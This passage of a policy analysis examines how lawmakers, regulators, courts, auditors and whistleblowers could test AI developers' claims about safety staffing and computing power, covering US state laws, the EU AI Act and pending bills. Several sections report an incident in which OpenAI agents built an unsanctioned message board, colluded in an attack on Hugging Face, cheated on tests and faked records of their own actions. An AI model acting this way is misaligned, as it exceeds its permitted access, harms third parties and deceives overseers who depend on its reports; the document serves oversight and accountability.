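Jacob Coxon made a broader claim when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote on 8 September that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, Boston 25 News reported. He accused them of "playing with our lives", according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks later and criticised the company's attitude to risk.

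Coxon's statement, as reported, contains no headcount, budget or dated warning that an investigator could compare with a company's files. A company can put winning first and still spend a lot on safety. His account would be easier to test if he described specific decisions, such as a release that Anthropic brought forward over its safety staff's objections.

### Letters from Congress

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and four other senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. OpenAI employees had recently said that the company rushed safety tests of its latest model. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20 percent promise. They also asked about agreements that might stop employees from reporting risks to regulators. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI* covered these agreements in detail.

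OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the promise had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but to one research problem rather than to safety in general. Kwon apparently gave no figure for the computing power Superalignment had received. Schatz's party controlled the Senate at the time, so a committee could have pressed for a figure, but none appears to have done so.

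The Hugging Face breach prompted many more letters.

| Sender | Date | Main subject | Deadline | Public reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five senators, led by Schatz | 22 July 2024 | The 20 percent promise, safety practices, employee agreements | 13 August 2024 | Letter from Kwon |
| 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar | 10 August 2026 | The breach (23 questions) | 24 August | Partial, on 31 August |
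| Casar | 2 September 2026 | Questions left unanswered in August | 15 September | None known |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | 9 September 2026 | The breach and limits on outside reviewers (7 questions) | 24 September | None known |
| Senator Josh Hawley | 9 September 2026 | The breach and similar incidents (16 questions) | 1 October | A press statement |
| 20 House Democrats, led by Casar | 29 October 2026 | Fired researchers and security incidents (11 sets of questions) | 13 November | None known |

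In Casar's first letter, he and his colleagues came close to asking about the two employees' claim (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that such an incident might happen, and whether it left models unmonitored by default during evaluations. They did not ask how many people worked on monitoring or how much computing power it received.

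OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees' warnings, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). Leaving them out probably carried no legal risk, because the law against false statements to Congress covers inquiries by a committee or another official body, and Casar was writing as an individual member.

OpenAI's reply relied largely on reports that the company and others had already published. Casar complained that it did not say how often models had reached the internet without permission, or whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. He had also asked Anthropic in August about its own security incidents, and called both companies' answers insufficient, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*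 (2026).

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was better placed to get answers because he chaired a subcommittee responsible for disaster management. He accused OpenAI of letting tests continue after it knew its agents were misbehaving, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He also asked for records of OpenAI's policies and procedures, CNA reported. A spokesman responded that OpenAI had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report. No fuller answer to Hawley appears to be public.

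OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee makes recommendations to the company's board. Blumenthal (2026) requested every recommendation that the board or company had rejected or failed to carry out. The answer could reveal more about insiders' warnings because it would show whether people responsible for safety had asked for resources and been refused, assuming they made their requests through the committee.

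Most of the letter-writers could not compel anything because Republicans controlled both chambers. The Next Web reported that the Speaker and Republican chairs also decided which hearings to schedule. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and Democrats will decide which of the unanswered letters to turn into subpoenas.

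They may have other priorities. The party's oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, but also a scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Lau and colleagues reported that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. A subpoena about the breach would reveal what happened to the 20 percent promise only if a chair also asked for those records.

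### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission for which he had given it money. A federal jury in California heard the case in April and May 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for more capable AI, testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and had disbanded teams that worked on long-term safety.

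Campbell testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question her, which was a stricter test than the employees who spoke to newspapers had faced. But OpenAI had never denied disbanding the teams, so her testimony mattered mostly as evidence of the company's priorities. The trial does not appear to have made public how much computing power Superalignment received.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late. A late claim fails even if every allegation in it is true, so the jury did not need to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Its verdict therefore does not support or contradict Campbell.

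A verdict on the merits might not have done much to test the safety claims either. Musk's case was about what OpenAI owed to its donors and its charitable purpose, so jurors could have ruled for him because of the company's profits and corporate structure without deciding whether it neglected safety. They could also have believed all of Campbell's testimony and still ruled for OpenAI.

### The SEC and the FTC

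In July 2024, news outlets reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that the company's confidentiality agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators and made them give up federal whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

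Departing staff had also faced terms that let OpenAI cancel shares they had already earned. Altman said in August 2024 that the company had removed those terms, along with clauses that stopped former employees from criticising it, CapEdge reported. Until then, an engineer who said publicly that OpenAI had given a safety team too few resources might have risked much of their savings.

The SEC has not announced any result from the OpenAI complaint, and its silence is no more informative than it was about Frances Haugen's complaints. The OpenAI complaint was about whether employees could speak, so a ruling in their favour would have made it easier for them to describe OpenAI's safety work but would not have tested whether their descriptions were accurate.

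The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It can demand internal documents before it brings a case, so it could compare a company's public statements about safety with the company's records. It has not said publicly whether it is looking at the staff or computing power devoted to safety, and it had published no finding by December 2026.

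Fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Iowa, Texas and Pennsylvania, also wrote to Altman on 3 August about OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe (State Attorneys General (2026)). Attorneys general won large judgments against Meta, but only after years of discovery.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The outsiders who saw the most of OpenAI's records had no legal powers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the records.

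They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had made. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on their tests, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

The reviewers could check part of what OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of that sample, the company invited them back and supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. They then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Congressional staff had no comparable way to tell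 how many of Boeing's e-mails were missing.

But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using since May. The agreed questions covered how the agents behaved and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated or what it planned to change. The reviewers therefore had no mandate to examine the two employees' warnings, or whether OpenAI had enough people watching its tests.

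The reviewers also could not run the unreleased model that played the main part in the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. The reviewers used AI agents to read most of the transcripts because there was too much text for three people, and they warned that these agents were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the misbehaving agents had faked some records of their own actions. The fakes the reviewers found were small tests, but the reviewers could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

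OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The reviewers said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers, and said this had influenced their editing, but they stood by their findings.

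This reverses the NTSB's arrangement with Boeing, since OpenAI, the company under review, decided what the reviewers could disclose. Casar called the reviewers "hand-picked", and Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of their requests. The reviewers praised OpenAI's openness, and the company did give them more data than it had first agreed to. But this openness was voluntary, and another company, or OpenAI after a more embarrassing incident, could refuse.

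According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need much more. Investigators would have to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Those steps are meant to explain why a model misbehaved, so someone testing a claim about resources would also need rosters, budgets and records of computing power.

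### The fired researchers

On 1 October 2026 news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that they worked on monitoring the company's models. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Greenblatt, one of the three people who reviewed the breach.

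The researchers said they had never given OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In an open letter, they wrote that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang told an executive when she opened a sensitive e-mail by accident. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

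OpenAI responded on 9 October that it did not fire people for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust more serious than anything the researchers' letter described. The company did not say what the breach was.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with leaking secrets, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that all three had recently voiced alarm in public, which could have given OpenAI a motive to remove them. But Korbak had also written that he was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with the company, which suggests that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism for some time. Nobody independent has published an examination of the messages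 or of OpenAI's internal investigation. House Democrats asked in October what the three had shared and with whom, but no answer is public.

The firings, whatever the reason for them, may make employees less willing to help outside reviewers. Wijk and colleagues spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained what they thought the agents were doing and how the company had compiled its data. An employee contacted by a reviewer now has to guess which answers OpenAI would consider confidential. One who thinks his team is understaffed is likely to be especially cautious, because the proof would be in the kind of internal record that the company wants to protect. Boeing's workers were in a clearer position with the NTSB, which had legal authority to question them.

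OpenAI says it wants more outside scrutiny. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with independent assessors who would work inside the company, and that it would announce details within weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The three fired researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise of independent assessors and feared that the company might use their dismissal as an excuse to break it. OpenAI did not say in its October statement whether employees could speak to the assessors without a manager's approval, or whether the assessors would see how it divides its staff and computing power between safety and other work.

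## What can existing laws make AI developers disclose?

No law in force in California or the European Union requires AI developers to publish their safety teams' headcount, budget or computing power, nor do the new laws in New York and Illinois. The state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. The European Commission has stronger powers. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed calls for "appropriate resources" for managing risk, and the Commission could probably ask for proof of those resources, but its known questions so far have been about other things.

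| Law | What developers must publish or report | What officials can demand | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days | Nothing further under SB 53 itself | $1 million per violation | Frameworks and model reports with redactions, yearly incident totals |
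| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, and a statement of ownership | Further reports, if the regulator makes rules requiring them | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from 2027 | Much the same as in New York, and an annual outside audit from 2028 | The auditor's report, with redactions | The same as in New York | The redacted audit report as well |
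| EU AI Act, enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | A summary of training data; serious incidents, if the model poses systemic risk | Documents, information and access to models | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The training data summary, but not usually answers to the Commission |

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template for their frontier AI laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties and the main penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google easily exceed.

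California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a company's safety framework must cover, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The list does not include staff, money or computing power. The closest item is the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its framework. A company could satisfy this by naming a responsible executive and a committee, without saying how many people work for them.

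Incident reports are unlikely to reveal more. The form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. It has no question about how many people were monitoring the model.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions, but the company could argue that this did not show such an increase in risk.

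California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand further records. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. He can also subpoena records under a separate state law on investigations, and staffing records might be evidence of whether a company followed its framework. But he would have to prove that the company broke the framework, not just that it had too few staff.

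Incident reports and employees' complaints are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, officials must publish anonymised yearly summaries of both. These will give outsiders some idea of how often people use the reporting channels, but they probably won't show whether any particular employee was right.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to require yearly figures for safety staff and computing power without a new law. Developers might challenge such a rule in court, but the Act's wording is broad and leaves the judgement largely to the office.

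### When does a small safety team break the law?

Suppose an engineer reports that five people are doing monitoring work that needs twenty. None of the three state laws sets a minimum staffing level like the one California set for nursing homes, so the shortage alone is probably not a violation.

The engineer has a better case if the company made a specific promise. If the company promised in its framework that staff would review every serious alert within 24 hours, and the logs show that they missed two-thirds of them, it has probably violated the framework, and California can seek a penalty for that. If the company promised only "robust monitoring", the attorney general has much less to test.

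This gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A company can also withdraw a promise it finds too expensive, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would at least know that the company had lowered its commitment, and its staff could say whether the justification was honest.

All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside its framework. If a company said today that it spent 20 percent of its computing power on preventing catastrophes, and its records showed 2 percent, California could sue even if the company's framework made no such promise. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's 20 percent promise from 2023 and Sam Altman's broader version from 2024 both predate the law.

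### Illinois's auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must check whether the company has followed its framework and met the law's other transparency rules. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. An auditor could therefore discover that a company had broken a promise about staffing before any insider complained.

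The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An executive with no staff or budget is arguably not empowered, and Harold Gehman made a similar point about NASA's safety officials. But the law does not require auditors to count staff, and an auditor might be satisfied with a job title and an organisation chart.

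The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the results. An auditor who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to criticise a client.

The company can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. It must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report, and state officials are entitled only to a redacted version. If the company treats its computing budget as a trade secret, the auditor might see the figure while the attorney general does not. The company would have to explain the redaction as far as it could without revealing the secret.

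### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The technical documentation that developers must keep for the European Commission has to include the computing power they used to train a model, but not the computing power they used to make it safe.

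A code of practice written for the Act goes further. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.2 of the code requires companies to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk human, financial and computational resources. This requirement covers every part of safety resourcing that insiders at AI developers have complained about.

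The code is voluntary, and companies may demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies and the Commission could also disagree about what "appropriate" means. A company could say that ten people are enough because software does most of the monitoring, and the Commission would need a technical basis for disagreeing. The measure may not cover researchers who work on long-term problems, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, since they may not be responsible for managing the risk of any current model.

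Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If a company relies on the code as proof of compliance, the Commission could probably ask for staff rosters and records of computing power to check whether it follows Measure 8.2. The company might object that the request went further than necessary, but it would risk a fine if it refused or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

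European fines can be far larger than American ones. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. California would have to prove more than a thousand violations to reach a similar sum.

If documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Before these powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to offer access. In May, OpenAI offered access to a new model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. An evaluation can reveal that a safeguard fails, but not whether the company had enough people working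 on it.

### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes the requests as legally binding. Developers of general-purpose models probably had to answer, because the EU AI Act allows fines for ignoring a request under Article 91. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term that for some other AI systems means a request companies can ignore.

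One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other was about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test models and how they monitored models after release. She said the companies had replied and officials were studying the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

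On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' attacks on other companies. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company might mention hiring more staff when describing those changes, but nothing made public suggests that the Commission asked for staff numbers.

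Both companies had told the Commission about their first incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But by November, Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, ECO reported. Even when the law requires a company to report incidents, it cannot report those it does not know about. This is one reason an insider's claim about weak monitoring matters, since a company with too few monitors could also report too few incidents.

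The Commission also has trouble checking what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including claims about computing power use. Like the House committee that investigated Boeing, the Commission has to trust a company to search its own files, unless it can compare the results with another source.

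### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no official can use it to demand records or fine a company that ignores it.

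The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company falsely told the public that an auditor had approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as deceptive, and California might treat it as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. But the accord sets no known minimum for safety staff or computing power, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures without considering whether enough people were carrying them out.

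### Which employees can report, and to whom?

Whistleblower protection depends on the employee's job, who receives the report and what it reveals. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law left out whistleblower protection, so employees in New York rely on an older general statute.

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they can tell | What they must reasonably believe |
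| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or similar colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | That there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| California's general law | Employees in any job | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | That the company has broken a law |
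| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | That there is a violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | The same employees as under SB 53 | The same recipients, and the state's emergency management agency | The same as under SB 53, but for breaches of the Illinois law |
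| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of the breach through work | Their employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | That the company has broken the AI Act or defeated its purpose |

SB 53 can protect an employee who reports a specific danger, even when the company has broken no rule. A safety researcher who reports that nobody is watching a test in which a model could attack a power grid may be protected, but a general complaint that the company spends too little on safety is probably not specific enough.

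Employees who know how a company divides its resources may be less protected than their colleagues. An accountant sees the safety budget, and the engineer who allocates computer chips knows how many each team receives. Neither is normally responsible for managing the risk of incidents, so SB 53's special protection would not cover them. California's general law would protect them if they had reasonable cause to believe that the figures revealed a violation, for example because the company had published different figures.

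In California, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask a judge for temporary protection while the case continues. Each side must prove much the same things as in an aviation worker's case, but the California employee can go straight to court instead of waiting for a Labor Department hearing.

The Illinois law protects employees less against retaliation. It forbids the practice, but its main list of penalties does not cover it, and it creates no right for individuals to sue. A dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

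California and Illinois also require large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its directors and officers at least every quarter, though it need not share a report with a director or officer accused in it. Directors who received repeated warnings about a staff shortage could not easily claim later that they did not know about it. But the company itself decides whether a complaint is justified.

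Employees anywhere can report anonymously through a channel that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an employee in San Francisco may find its protection hard to enforce against an American employer.

None of the state provisions lists outside research groups among those an employee can tell. A researcher who gave METR a staff roster could lose his job or be sued for breaching confidentiality, even if the roster proved his claim. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved their contacts with an outside reviewer. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, but a private conversation with researchers does not clearly count as one.

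Under SB 53, a covered employee could instead give the same roster to California's attorney general if the employee had reasonable cause to believe it revealed a breach or a serious danger. The attorney general may pass such a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not have to investigate it or tell the public whether it was true.

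## Who could compel a developer's safety budget, and what new bodies are proposed?

Several existing bodies could demand an AI developer's records of how it divides its computing power. Each would need a different legal basis, and most would normally keep the records secret. None of the main federal bills pending in December 2026 would make developers publish what they spend on safety. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would send licensed inspectors into the largest companies.

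### One claim, seven investigators

Suppose a developer announces in March 2026 that its catastrophic-risk team will get 20 percent of its computing power, and in December an employee says the team has had about 4 percent. The promise resembles the one OpenAI made in 2023, but it comes after California's frontier AI law took effect. The developer is a private company that operates in California, Illinois and Europe and has signed the EU's code of practice.

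In the table, "(inference)" marks a legal argument that apparently nobody has tested. Every entry in the last column is inferred from how long earlier cases took.

| Who asks | Legal ground | If the company refuses | What the public sees | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional committee | Congress might legislate on the subject | Contempt vote, then possible prosecution or a civil suit | Whatever the committee publishes | About 18 months with cooperation, years without |
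| SEC | The company may have misled investors | Court order, then contempt | Usually nothing, unless the SEC brings a case | Nearly four years, or never |
| FTC | The company may have deceived consumers, or the FTC is studying the industry | Court order, then contempt | A case, or a study without trade secrets | One to four years |
| California's attorney general | A false statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's safety framework | Court order, then contempt | Usually nothing before a lawsuit | Two to five years from lawsuit to verdict |
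| European Commission | The code requires appropriate resources for managing risk (inference) | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | Usually nothing | Weeks or months for an answer, unknown for a finding |
| Private plaintiff | The records are relevant to a lawsuit over the promise (inference) | The judge can fine the company or let jurors assume the worst | Exhibits at trial, but little after a settlement | Two years or more |
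| Outside auditor in Illinois | The company put the promise in its safety framework (inference) | A state penalty (inference) | A redacted report | 2028 at the earliest |

If the company meant in March to deliver 20 percent and changed its mind in June, it broke its promise, but its announcement was honest. The SEC, the FTC and California would have a much stronger case if the company had said in September that the team was getting 20 percent, because they could check that statement against September's records. The SEC would also have to show that the statement mattered to investors, which it can do for a private company that sells shares. The FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to customers, many of whom choose a chatbot without thinking about its maker's research teams.

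To obtain a developer's safety budget, Congress and the European Commission would not have to show that anyone lied. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act also lets the FTC study an industry by ordering companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar study of social media took almost four years. The FTC could send all the leading developers the same questions about safety staff and computing power, and define the terms itself, but it is not known to have done so.

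Finding a private plaintiff might be the hardest part of a lawsuit. The employee could sue over retaliation, but probably not over a promise the company made to the public. An investor who bought shares because of the promise would have a better claim, but would have difficulty proving that the promise was the reason for buying.

An employee who wants the public to know should probably go to a congressional committee. It can publish confidential records that the FTC would have to leave out, as the House did with Boeing's e-mails. A subpoena issued early in 2027 would also remain in force for nearly two years, until the next House takes office. An employee who mainly wants the safety team to get its chips might do better with the FTC, since a company facing a large fine may change its allocation before anyone publishes a finding.

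### Would the records answer the question?

Large developers use software called a scheduler to assign chips to jobs. Its logs normally show who ran each job, how many chips it used and for how long, but they may not show what the job was for. If a safety researcher borrowed another team's account, the job would be logged under that team. The company may also have deleted old logs, as Boeing did with its security footage, so an investigator should first send a letter telling the company to preserve the logs it still has.

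Even with complete logs, the result depends on which chip-hours the company counts. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The team used 2.88 million of these, or 4 percent. But half the chips were answering customers' questions, and the company says its promise covered only research. Excluding those chips doubles the team's share to 8 percent. If the company also counts 8 million chip-hours it used to teach its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, the total reaches about 30 percent, and the company can claim to have exceeded its promise.

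The employee would have the better argument, because the company promised the computing power to a particular team. If it had promised 20 percent "for safety", even an investigator with every log might not be able to tell whether it had kept the promise.

No American law defines safety spending for AI developers. The proposed FRONTIER Act defines AI development spending and uses it to set how large a company must be before the heavier duties apply. The definition covers training, modification, security and evaluation, so a developer could report the total without separating the cost of testing a model for dangers from the cost of building it. Congress could amend the bill to require developers to report those costs separately.

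### No accident board and no licence

The United States has no permanent board that investigates AI accidents. The nearest precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to review major computer intrusions. Its members were government officials and private-sector experts, and it had no subpoena power.

The board's best-known review concerned a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read US officials' e-mail through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft cooperated, and the board reported in April 2024, less than eight months after taking up the case. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft had a culture of giving too little priority to investment in security, but it apparently gave no figure for what Microsoft spent. The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct a public explanation of how the hackers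 had obtained a crucial key.

Like the contractors that helped the shuttle commissions, Microsoft had a government customer to keep. A company with less to lose might have refused to help. At its hearing *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs considered whether to give the board more power. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a subpoena would be a "basic and useful mechanism" when a company had profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024). Another witness opposed the idea.

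The board's weak legal footing mattered more in the end. It existed under an executive order, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of telephone companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have made the board permanent by law, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would also have allowed software suppliers and private security experts to serve as members, who understand intrusions well but may have worked for the company under review or its competitors.

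AI developers also have no licensing regulator like the FAA. In his order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to new models. The order explicitly does not authorise licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Licensing would change the employee's position considerably, because a regulator could make adequate staffing a condition of the licence, ask for the figures every year and withhold approval without first proving that anyone had lied.

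### The pending bills

All bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | What it would create | Does it reach safety resourcing? | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | An independent board with subpoena power | Only as a cause of a cyber incident, near miss or wider weakness | Introduced in September |
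| ROOT CAUSE Act | A review board inside a DHS agency | Only as a cause of a major cyber incident | Introduced on 18 November |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection from retaliation | It protects some people who report a shortage, but obtains no records | In committee since May 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Inspections of the largest developers | Yes, if the inspector chooses to ask | Introduced in July, under revision |
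| American AI Security Act | Government tests before a model's release | Probably not | Introduced on 10 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A power to slow or shut down AI systems | No | Introduced in July |

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the first of these boards. It would have five members and could not regulate, but it would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov reports that the subpoena power is meant to help investigators find organisational as well as technical causes. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the board could demand staff lists and find that too few people were watching the tests. It could also examine near misses and failures of government oversight. But giving a team only 4 percent of a company's computing power is not a cyber incident, so the employee in the example would probably have to show that the shortage had left a security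 weakness.

Through the ROOT CAUSE Act, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, want to put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on access to information but no subpoenas. A majority of the board's members would have to vote for each investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board might have to judge CISA's own response to an attack. Congress avoided this kind of conflict of interest in air crash investigations by separating the NTSB from the Department of Transportation.

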